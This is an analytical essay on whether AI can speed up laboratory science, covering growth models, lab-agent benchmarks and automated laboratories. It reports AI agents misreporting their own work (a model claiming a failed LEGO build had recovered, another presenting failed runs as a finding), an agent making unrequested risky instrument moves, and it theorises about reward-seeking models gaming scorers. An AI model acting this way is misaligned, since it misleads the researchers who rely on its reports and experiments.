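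The same cars have a good safety record. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Waymo's own analysis of 271 million miles found 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. But only a large error would erase differences of this size.

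Crash rates don't show how well a car handles construction closures, so a car can be safer than a human driver on average and still mishandle a situation that most people would recognise at once. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million miles implies about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. A large fleet needs a long time to find problems this rare, and even longer to show that a fix has worked.

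Waymo is good evidence for Lee's claim that working technology can take many years to spread, but weaker evidence that bodies are the reason. The cars could steer and brake well but lacked the judgement to stay out of a closed lane. Better AI might have avoided much of the delay, as Cotra argued about self-driving cars in the debate. Mistakes are also easier to tolerate in laboratories. If a robot drops a tube of harmless bacteria, its owner loses a sample and can try again without the permit a driverless car needs. People can also step in, as they do with driverless taxis. Brooks notes that remote staff still watch the taxis and occasionally send them instructions.

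### How much faster thinking speeds up a project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that AI can do s times faster. That part now takes pT/s, and the rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

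S = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, S can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

If the detergent maker's enzyme project takes 24 months, and the researchers spend 14 of them reading, planning, analysing and writing and the other 10 growing bacteria, purifying enzymes and measuring them, then p is 14/24, or about 0.58.

| Speed of thinking | Months of thinking | Months of physical work | Total months | Overall speed-up |
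|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 14 | 10 | 24 | 1 |
| As now | 14 | 5 | 19 | 1.3 |
| 10 times faster | 1.4 | 10 | 11.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 times faster | 0.14 | 10 | 10.14 | 2.4 |
| 100 times faster | 0.14 | 5 | 5.14 | 4.7 |

Speeding up the thinking from 10 times to 100 times faster saves only about five weeks, because by then physical work takes almost all the time. Halving the physical time barely helps while people do the thinking, but it nearly doubles the overall speed once AI does it. Laboratory automation therefore becomes more valuable if AI makes thinking much faster.

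The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a similar limit across a whole economy. In their model, tasks complement one another, so the slowest-improving ones, which they call weak links, limit total output. If no more tasks are automated, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do.

### Fewer experiments, or more at once

Amdahl's formula assumes that the physical work stays the same and only the thinking changes. But thinking also determines which experiments people run. Suppose the 10 months of physical work consist of ten one-month rounds, each testing one altered enzyme. If better predictions let the team find a good enzyme after four rounds, the project would take 4.14 months, almost six times faster. Choosing better experiments would save six months even if the thinking got no faster.

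The team could also test all ten enzymes at once. The physical work would then take one month and the project 1.14 months, which is 21 times faster. This needs up to ten times the equipment, and it works only if the researchers can list all ten enzymes at the start. If the choice of the fifth enzyme depends on how the fourth one failed, they have to test the fourth first. Many projects fall between these two cases. With two rounds of five enzymes, the second planned from the results of the first, the project would take 2.14 months, or about 11 times faster.

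Faster thinking and parallel work also help each other, because a team that can run a hundred tests at once needs someone to plan and interpret them all. Periodic's scientists had more data than they could interpret, so *When Bits Hit Atoms* goes too far when it asserts that any contact with physical reality will always become the bottleneck. But once AI had cleared such a backlog, the experiments could easily become the slow part again.

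Some waiting remains no matter how many machines there are. If the detergent maker needs to know whether the enzyme survives a year in the bottle, the direct test takes a year. Chemists can store samples at a higher temperature and use the faster decay to predict the result, but then they have to trust the prediction.

### Simpler hands and redesigned workplaces

Another reply is that machines don't need humanlike hands for most work. Binder points to split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. People who have lost a hand use them to farm and weld. Robots with ordinary cameras and simple grippers already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Prosthesis users show that a capable mind can do a lot with a crude gripper, but they also rely on the rest of a human body, including feeling in the arm and shoulder.

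Owners can also change the work to suit the machine. A robot arm doesn't have to grip a drill if an engineer bolts the drill to its wrist. Brooks himself gives an example from shipping, where companies now use soft packaging that suction cups can grab easily, and engineers have improved the cups. Biologists similarly adopted plates of small wells in standard sizes, which a machine can hold and fill in the same way whatever the wells contain. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs.

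Brooks and Binder therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Brooks is mainly attacking the claim that a humanoid could take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. He expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years, with wheels, grippers and varying numbers of arms, and he expects people to still call them humanoids. Wheels would also avoid a danger he sees in walking robots. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times heavier, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one while it walks.

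Redesign also takes time, since someone has to design and test the new equipment and replace what is already there. A new laboratory could include suitable benches and tubes from the start, but in an old one full of instruments built for human fingers, keeping a technician might be cheaper.

### How fast industry could build the machines

Companies would want to mass-produce robots that were good enough to be useful, but Epoch AI notes that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought expects physical growth to start later than rapid AI improvement and to proceed more slowly. It describes three stages of this growth. In the first, AI directs human workers, which would let industry grow before there were many robots. The second stage is robot factories that run themselves, and the third is machines that build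 things at very small physical scales.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the most detailed public estimates of the pace. Part 1 describes an industrial economy already organised to expand itself, and Part 2 estimates how long today's economy would take to become one. Part 3 allows for companies changing how they make things, and Part 4 covers only energy.

| Part | Main assumptions | Estimate |
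|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machines replace all workers, production methods stay as in 2017, and all output goes into growth | Output doubles every 9 to 14 months |
| 2 | The economy starts out as it is today, and people consume at least as much as they do now | Energy output doubles in about four years, then again in about two |
| 3 | Companies switch to methods that suit cheap labour, all of them already in use or used in the past | Output doubles every four to eight months |
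| 4 | Robots mass-produce a minimal solar system, including types of solar cell not yet made at scale | The energy supply could double in ten days to a month |

The calculation in Part 1 is simplest with a single industry. Suppose that making $1 of output uses up $0.50 of materials and wears out $0.05 of equipment, leaving $0.45 to build more capacity. If it takes $0.60 of equipment and buildings to produce $1 a year, the industry can grow at 0.45/0.60, or 0.75 a year, and doubles in about 11 months. Binder does this for 398 industries at once. If x lists what each industry produces in a year, the fastest steady growth rate g satisfies

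x = Ax + Dx + gKx,

where A records what the industries buy from one another, D what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings they need for each dollar of yearly output. Robots and computers enter as two more industries. Robots that cost ten times Binder's $30,000, running on ten times as much computing, would still allow the economy to double in just over two years. Consumption slows growth too, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would double about every 20 months.

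Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose new equipment in the single industry starts working six months after the industry makes it. The growth rate then satisfies g = 0.75e^(−0.5g), which gives about 0.57 a year, so the industry doubles every 15 months instead of every 11. If the equipment were ten times as productive, the industry would double ten times as often without the delay, about every five weeks. With the delay, it would double every three and a half months, only about four times as often as before. Part 1 assumes an average wait of six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

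Part 2 is more relevant to the next few decades because it starts with existing factories. The United States makes a lot of consumer goods and comparatively little machinery, so it would first have to build the machines that make machines. Energy is slow to expand because power stations need a lot of equipment. Robots would still go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, since building even that many would take up only a small part of industry.

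In Part 3, the main savings come from no longer building offices and other things for people, using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returning to older methods that needed more workers but less machinery. A 1947 steel mill might make sense again if its fifty workers were cheap robots. Binder is confident about the savings from offices but much less sure about the rest. Part 4 applies the same idea to solar power, with panels meant to last one year instead of 25. Its estimate is an upper limit on how fast energy could grow, and Binder thinks chips, robots and other complex machinery could well limit economic growth more than energy does.

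A reader of Part 1 similarly objected that extra money might not speed up an industry as complicated as chipmaking. Binder doubted this, because chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but he admitted he hadn't studied the question in detail and said the tables might hide a shortage inside a larger category. This is a serious gap, because input-output tables can't show whether a few specialised suppliers can expand tenfold. All four parts also assume that AI can already do the work and that someone has already designed the machines, so they don't answer Brooks or Lee on whether those machines will be dexterous and durable.

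A fast build-out would mostly give science more laboratories. More experiments could then run at the same time, but tests that depend on earlier results would still have to wait for them.

### Estimating delays one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. It suggests that researchers pick one technology and define it precisely, state what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimate how long development would take or what it would need. They could then vary the assumptions and see how the answer changes. The only public example Epoch AI could think of was Binder's solar design.

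Epoch AI defends this kind of forecasting by citing past successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could propel a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose the examples because they worked, and that a list of failed attempts might look much worse. It also responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by arguing that if a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

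The method would suit experimental science well, because a researcher could list the steps needed to develop a better battery, for example, and ask which of them AI could shorten, skip or run in parallel. The list would be least reliable for steps that depend on earlier discoveries and for failures that nobody has seen yet. Someone planning driverless cars in 2009 would surely have listed crashes, but might not have allowed for a second round of fixes to keep the cars out of roadworks.

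## Do gains on checkable tasks improve experimental work?

Binder and Cotra expect models that are more capable in general to be better at running experiments too, whereas Reed expects models to improve mostly at what they have practised. Researchers could settle this by training one copy of a model on mathematics and code, leaving another copy as it was, and seeing which does better in a laboratory. Most evidence is less direct. It comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways, and developers rarely disclose everything the models were trained on. But several studies have put models in charge of real or simulated instruments, and the models' mistakes are often more informative than their scores.

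### Operating a real microscope

An atomic force microscope has a very sharp tip on the end of a tiny flexible beam, called a cantilever. It moves the tip over a surface and measures how the beam bends. It can detect steps a single atom high. The operator has to choose a cantilever, bring the tip to the surface without crashing it, tune the controls that hold the tip at the right distance, and interpret the image.

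In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Nature Communications, 2025), Mandal, Soni and colleagues connected language models to an atomic force microscope through a system called AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant). A planner reads the request and passes it to one of two agents. One agent consults the microscope's documentation and writes code that moves the tip and takes images, and the other improves and analyses the images. The same language model runs the planner and both agents.

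To test the system, Mandal and colleagues wrote AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks. Sixty-six tasks used the agent that operates the microscope and 52 used the agent that analyses images, so some needed both. Four models attempted every task three times.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code (21.7% of attempts) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7% | Passing the task to the wrong agent (28.3%) |
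| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | Faulty code (32%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code (32%), then the wrong agent (27.3%) |

GPT-4o, the best of the four, did much worse when a task combined different kinds of work. It succeeded on 88.3% of tasks that mainly required following the documentation, but on only 23.3% of those that also required analysing an image.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had consistently beaten the other models on earlier tests of materials science questions, but it failed about half the time in this study. Mandal and colleagues conclude that knowing a subject does not translate into experimental ability. Four models are too few to show how closely the two are related, and GPT-3.5, the weakest, still came last. But the study shows that a quiz can rank models in the wrong order for experimental ability. Claude mostly failed at coordinating tools, which a quiz doesn't test, and it did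 no better when the researchers connected it to the tools differently.

None of these failures came from physical clumsiness, because the microscope's own motors made the movements. GPT-4o's main problem was code that didn't work. If a later model avoided those errors and made no new ones, its failure rate would drop from 29% to about 7%. All four models came out in 2024 or earlier, and models have since become far better at writing code, largely by practising on tasks that a computer can check. AFMBench is evidence against judging experimental skill by quizzes, but it also gives a reason to expect that practice at coding will help models use any instrument that software controls. Agents already operate larger equipment. *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo et al., 2026) demonstrates a system that interprets images and controls instruments at an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory.

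Better coding would not fix every problem, though, because code can run without errors and still do something nobody asked for. An earlier version of the AFMBench study, *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025), describes GPT-4o making risky tip movements when it was told only to change the cantilever. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking". GPT-4o also completed all of a task with one wording of the instructions but only part of it with another.

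### A simulated biology laboratory

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 11 kinds of task, including photographing documents, controlling household devices and building with LEGO. Its laboratory and robots are simulated, although the abstract refers to real physical environments.

In the biology laboratory, the model has to complete a drug-screening experiment using one robot arm that pipettes liquids and another that moves plates between instruments. It can look through cameras and take readings, but it can't see how much liquid each container holds. It also isn't told which faults the simulator will introduce, such as a missing pipette tip, a drifting instrument, or an operation that has only part of its intended effect. The model performs one operation at a time on a limited budget. If something seems to have gone wrong, it has to look again before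 deciding what to do, much as an experimenter does when a control fails.

Each run gets a score from 0 to 1:

score = 0.30G + 0.20C + 0.15R + 0.15E + 0.10S + 0.10D

G measures whether the right liquids ended up in the right places, C whether the model confirmed the state of the laboratory by camera, R its recovery from faults, E its efficiency, S its safety, and D how well it turned its plans into commands. The average scores ranged from 59% to 85%, but these aren't the shares of the experiments that the models completed, since a model that got every liquid wrong and did everything else perfectly would score 70%. Dai and colleagues also defined a strict pass, which requires a model to meet every scientific goal, but they compared the models by the weighted score.

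The most useful comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra is ahead on digital tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points and Sol 162 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol.

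Dai and colleagues ran both models with two harnesses, Codex and Pi. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of what has happened and feeds the results back to the model.

| Task (scores in %) | Sol, Codex | Astra, Codex | Sol, Pi | Astra, Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | 76.5 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 59.0 |
| Designing a LEGO structure that does a job | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
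| Building a specified LEGO structure | 10 | 50 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Recognising a partly hidden object | 40 | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| Controlling household devices | 95.2 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 99.1 |
| Diagnosing patients from recorded vital signs | 53.3 | 44.8 | 58.6 | 60.0 |

The older model did better in the biology laboratory with both harnesses. With Codex, the difference of under three points could easily be chance, because each system had only 10 to 30 runs per task. If individual runs had a standard deviation of about 20 points and each model had 20 runs, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about six points. The 22-point difference with Pi is less likely to be chance. However, Sol's score ranged from 68% to 85% across the four harnesses that Dai and colleagues tried, so Astra may have worked badly with Pi. These results illustrate the argument in Zhu and Cai's *From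 Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that a score should be attributed to the combination of model, harness and environment.

Astra's gains carried over to some other tasks, such as designing LEGO structures, where it scored twice as high as Sol whichever harness it used. If one general ability explained everything, Astra should also have improved in the laboratory. Practice on specific tasks doesn't easily explain such a large LEGO gain either, unless OpenAI trained Astra on something similar. Playground found a correlation of 0.81 between coding and robot skill across 21 models of widely varying ability. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, because even with a correlation that strong, the better coder of two similar models can easily be worse at robot tasks.

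#### Noticing that something went wrong

Many of the failures in *Words to World* occurred because the models did not check their surroundings often enough or misinterpreted what they observed. When more of an object was hidden, they did not look at it from more angles. In household tasks with timing requirements, they often scheduled an action but failed to get the device or the room into the required state by the deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 of 15 such tasks, and Astra and Sol each did so in eight.

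Dai and colleagues also examined cases where LEGO pieces slipped or fell during assembly. Astra recovered in 4 of 10 cases and Opus 5 in 5 of 10. In one failure, the supporting bricks had moved about seven centimetres, but Opus 5 reported that it had recovered and kept planning to build in the original location. A laboratory robot making the same mistake might dispense a sample where a tube used to be.

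Practice at programming may not teach a model to check for errors that nothing reports. A faulty program usually produces an error message or fails a test, but a pipette that delivers half the intended volume gives no such signal, so the model has to decide to check the volume.

Sol made at least one kind of decision about what to observe reasonably well. In the medical task, it could choose how many further hours of a patient's signals to see. It used 6.4 hours on average and put a correct diagnosis first for 56.7% of patients. When the researchers made it use a fixed nine hours, the figure was 53.3%. With about 30 cases, that is a difference of one patient, so the extra observation seems to have added little. Choosing measurements economically is a large part of experimental work, though here Sol was choosing from recorded data.

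### When people supply the hands

Another way to separate knowledge from physical skill is to have people do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was part of research into whether AI increases biological risks.

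The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. They worked alone on five tasks and could attempt each as often as they liked. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many participants would complete a particular sequence of three tasks.

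Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without.

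The benefit was much clearer on digital tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models outperformed those without on seven of eight biology benchmarks. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that it is easier for a model to help a beginner answer a question than finish an experiment.

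A lack of robots can't explain the low completion rates in the trial, because the participants did the physical work themselves. But they were beginners, and they also had to decide what to ask the models. An experienced technician might have got more from the same advice. So might a beginner whose AI assistant watched through a camera and spoke through an earpiece, which Lee expects to become possible well before robots can do everything people do. The trial therefore measures how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners who consulted them on a laptop, not how well a current model could direct an experiment.

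### Uneven results without a laboratory

Models perform unevenly at research on computers, so lacking bodies can't be the only reason they lag in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running finished models and serving them to users.

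The lower figure is for programming, supposedly the models' strength. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of the jobs that researchers handed over, since watching a training run may be easier than writing fast, reliable code for thousands of chips. Still, work can be hard even when software can test it. Watching a training run, which the agents did well, also resembles part of laboratory work, because a technician watches a long process for signs of trouble. But software continuously records the state of a training run in numbers, whereas a laboratory process may need someone to look at it.

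OpenAI's agents are also improving quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, as EconoTimes notes, so the increase may not be entirely due to better models.

The figures for longer tasks matter for science because experiments can take weeks. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, doubling a task's length would reduce a 46% success rate to 0.46², or 21%. The actual rate for the longer tasks was 35%. Agents may correct some of their earlier mistakes, or researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks suitable. In either case, success does not necessarily collapse as tasks get longer.

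#### Mistaking a fault for a finding

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded six models by the standards they expect of employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An employee's work would have to meet all of them, so Epoch would still send back work at this level.

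One task was to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on the length of their answers too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A biologist would make the same mistake by concluding that an enzyme doesn't work when its purification had failed.

Astra could have raised the limit and repeated the failed runs entirely on a computer, so a robot body or a faster laboratory would not have helped. A model that makes this kind of mistake would probably make it more often with real instruments, which produce more misleading results and make tests more expensive to repeat.

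In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six newer models, and none met the standard for employees on any task, according to Hong's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, so even the best benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work on less tidy tasks.

But AI can do some of Epoch AI's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye say they removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that job. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always make the models look unready.

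Outsiders may find it hard to catch mistakes like Astra's in other automated research, because they may not be able to tell from code alone that a fifth of an experiment's runs returned nothing. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems that automate some part of research, mostly on computers. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

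### What varied training could spread

If RL in many varied environments produces skills that carry over, as Barnett and colleagues predict, some unwelcome habits might carry over too. With a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, because each narrower strategy gets fewer chances to earn a reward. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model tries to work out what will score well and does that.

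Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 rewarded attempts, and each time a habit is rewarded, the odds that the model will use it again rise by 1%. The model starts out using each of two habits 1% of the time. One helps only with a particular instrument's software, and the other helps with every instrument. If all the training uses that one instrument, the model ends up using both habits 99.5% of the time. If the training is spread evenly over 100 instruments, the general habit still reaches 99.5%, but the specific one is rewarded only ten times and stays at about 1.1%.

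Checking that an action worked before starting the next one is a general habit of this kind, and it would be valuable with an instrument the model had never used. But every RL environment has a scorer, so working out what the scorer rewards can also raise the model's score in all of them. Broad training could therefore strengthen both habits.

Making the scorers more accurate helps only up to a point. If a scorer can be fooled, a model that seeks reward scores higher than one that does the work honestly. Both score the same when the scorer can't be fooled, so training doesn't favour either. The difference would then show up only later, for example in a laboratory where the measurement is easier to fool. A reward-seeking model asked to find an enzyme that survives heat might choose test conditions in which the colour changes even without any enzyme.

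This makes transfer harder to detect. A reward-seeking model might score well on an unfamiliar instrument because it guessed how the evaluators would grade it, and the score could be mistaken for better experimental skill. Independent measurements, like those in the dye experiment, would avoid much of this problem.

### A direct test of transfer

To test directly whether training on digital tasks improves experimental work, a developer could train one copy of a model only on digital tasks and a second on laboratory instruments, and leave a third unchanged. All three would then use the same harness to operate instruments that none of them had encountered. They would have the manuals, but the instruments would have some hidden faults. The developer would check the finished samples with separate equipment.

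If the digitally trained copy did better than the untrained one, digital practice would have improved experimental work. The laboratory-trained copy's success rate would show how much improvement was possible. If the untrained copy succeeded 40% of the time, the digitally trained copy 50% and the laboratory-trained copy 70%, digital practice would have provided a third of the benefit of laboratory practice.

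The instruments would have to be unusual, or have altered controls, because the internet is full of advice about common ones. The test would also need many more attempts than the 10 to 30 in *Words to World*. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 40% to 50% would require about 385 attempts per copy. If each attempt took an hour, each copy would need one instrument continuously for 16 days. A large AI company could afford this, and a simulated laboratory could give a preliminary answer much sooner.

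The researchers should also record which faults each copy handled. Digital training might make a model much better at writing an instrument's control code but no better at noticing that a pipette had delivered half the intended volume. More coding practice would then be unlikely to help the model notice such faults, and the developer would have a good reason to pay for laboratory time.

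## What automated laboratories have done, and what people still did

Several groups have connected AI to working laboratories, so we have direct evidence of which parts of an experiment machines have taken over. Automated laboratories have clearly improved processes that people already knew how to run. With supervision, they have begun to add procedures that their builders didn't plan for. They have also produced explanations for their results, but people have nearly always had to determine whether those explanations were right. People also prepared materials, moved samples or fixed faults, even in laboratories that their owners call autonomous.

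### From robot scientists to Coscientist

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described a robot scientist called Adam. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to look for enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Adam proposed genes that might encode these enzymes, then tested the proposals by growing yeast strains that lacked those genes. King's group confirmed its conclusions by hand. Adam could produce real, if narrow, explanations because its software dealt with one organism and one kind of question.

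Many later systems were built to find better process settings. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes an automated line from 2021 that could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, initially solar cells, per working day. The same group's later system, SPINBOT, explored ten settings for making another type of solar cell and produced cells with efficiencies above 23%.

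Language models then made it possible to give laboratory equipment instructions in ordinary English. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system built around OpenAI's GPT-4 that could search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate a pipetting robot. The researchers asked it to carry out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms, using a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. It got the name of one command wrong, found the right one in the manual and corrected the program. Chemical analysis detected the intended product of each reaction.

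People moved the plates by hand in that test but made none of the decisions. In an easier test, identifying three colours, Coscientist needed a prompt to think about how colours absorb light. When it ran a caffeine sample at a remote laboratory, the instrument injected an air bubble along with the liquid. Boiko and colleagues concluded that remote laboratories need automatic quality control.

### A-Lab's disputed discoveries

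A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its software proposes recipes based on published ones for similar materials. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure its X-ray diffraction pattern. If the software estimates that the target material makes up half of the sample or less, it tries another recipe, using what it has learned about which ingredients react with each other.

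*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Some manual help raised the total to 43. A few months later, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) examined all 43 and argued that none was new.

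Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. In a disordered crystal, different elements can occupy the same kind of position at random, as sodium and potassium can in a crystal that mixes sodium chloride and potassium chloride. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets lists only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. A predicted ordered crystal may therefore look new when chemists already know the disordered version, and the two can have very similar diffraction patterns. Leeman and colleagues also found samples whose patterns fitted a mixture of known compounds better than the target. In their view, anyone who claims a new material must check whether known materials could explain the same data, as well as whether the new one fits.

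In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues accept part of this. They explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They re-examined the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, leaving four inconclusive. They also removed a compound mistakenly included in the training data, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets.

The correction doesn't fully resolve the disagreement, because the revised paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, A-Lab made most of its targets, though many samples contained a lot of other material. Leeman and colleagues were asking whether A-Lab had discovered anything, and the revised paper no longer claims that it did.

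A-Lab remains good evidence that a machine can find ways to make a chosen material. Thirty of its 36 successes came from recipes modelled on published ones. Its trial-and-error stage improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. People then obtained two more targets through ordinary bench work, by regrinding some of the failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

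The weak point was reading diffraction patterns, a skill Periodic Labs later trained Neon in. Cubuk, Periodic's co-founder, co-wrote the A-Lab paper.

### GPT-5 and cheaper protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had reduced the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a method of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to obtain a lysate, the liquid containing the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with amino acids, salts, an energy source and other ingredients. Researchers have worked on these mixtures for years, but the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

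Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the experiment in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, with four wells for each recipe, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of protein. At Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, robot arms and a track moved the plates between machines that dispensed the liquids, kept them warm and measured the results. The reactions usually ran for 20 hours at 30 °C. The test protein glows green, so a brighter well contained more of it. Software returned the measurements to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

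#### Checking the designs

A recipe can look sensible but be impossible for the machines to make, so a program checked that each design had the right layout, controls and number of repeats, and that it used available ingredients in permitted volumes. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail these checks.

After the laboratory had run the 480 plates, only two were found to have fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a basic solution to make room for other ingredients, and the recipes exceeded the permitted total volume. In the other, it converted units incorrectly, which left only two sugars in every well. Smith and colleagues added a check to prevent the first error from happening again.

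Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures the machines followed. GPT-5 chose what to mix within limits people had set, so the low error rate is weak evidence of whether GPT-5 could have programmed the laboratory itself.

Passing the checks also didn't show that a recipe would work well. In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues had another language model score the designs in the role of a senior scientist. Some of the best recipes came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scores. For this problem, the AI's scores were not an obvious substitute for running the experiment.

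#### Six rounds

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added some ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained a computer, internet access, a key paper and fuller data, and staff changed the DNA and improved the lysate |
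| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | The approach was much the same as in round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric written by experts helped to select the designs |

The key paper, a preprint by Olsen and colleagues, described the cheapest recipe then known. GPT-5 also now had data on dispensing errors and on how long each plate had actually been warm. The warm times mattered because some plates waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

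Performance jumped in round 4, when GPT-5 had access to tools and papers and the experiments used new DNA and a better lysate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) connects the record result with GPT-5's access to tools and papers, and doesn't mention the new DNA or lysate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that these changes make it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Smith and colleagues could have separated the causes by rerunning some round 3 recipes with the new materials, and by giving only one of two copies of GPT-5 the tools.

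There is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. Before it had the preprint, it suggested adding ribose, potassium phosphate and cheaper building blocks for RNA, all of which Olsen and colleagues had independently found important. GPT-5 may have worked this out from the results or recalled it from related research. Staff bought the suggested ingredients that were commercially available, and several ended up in the best recipes.

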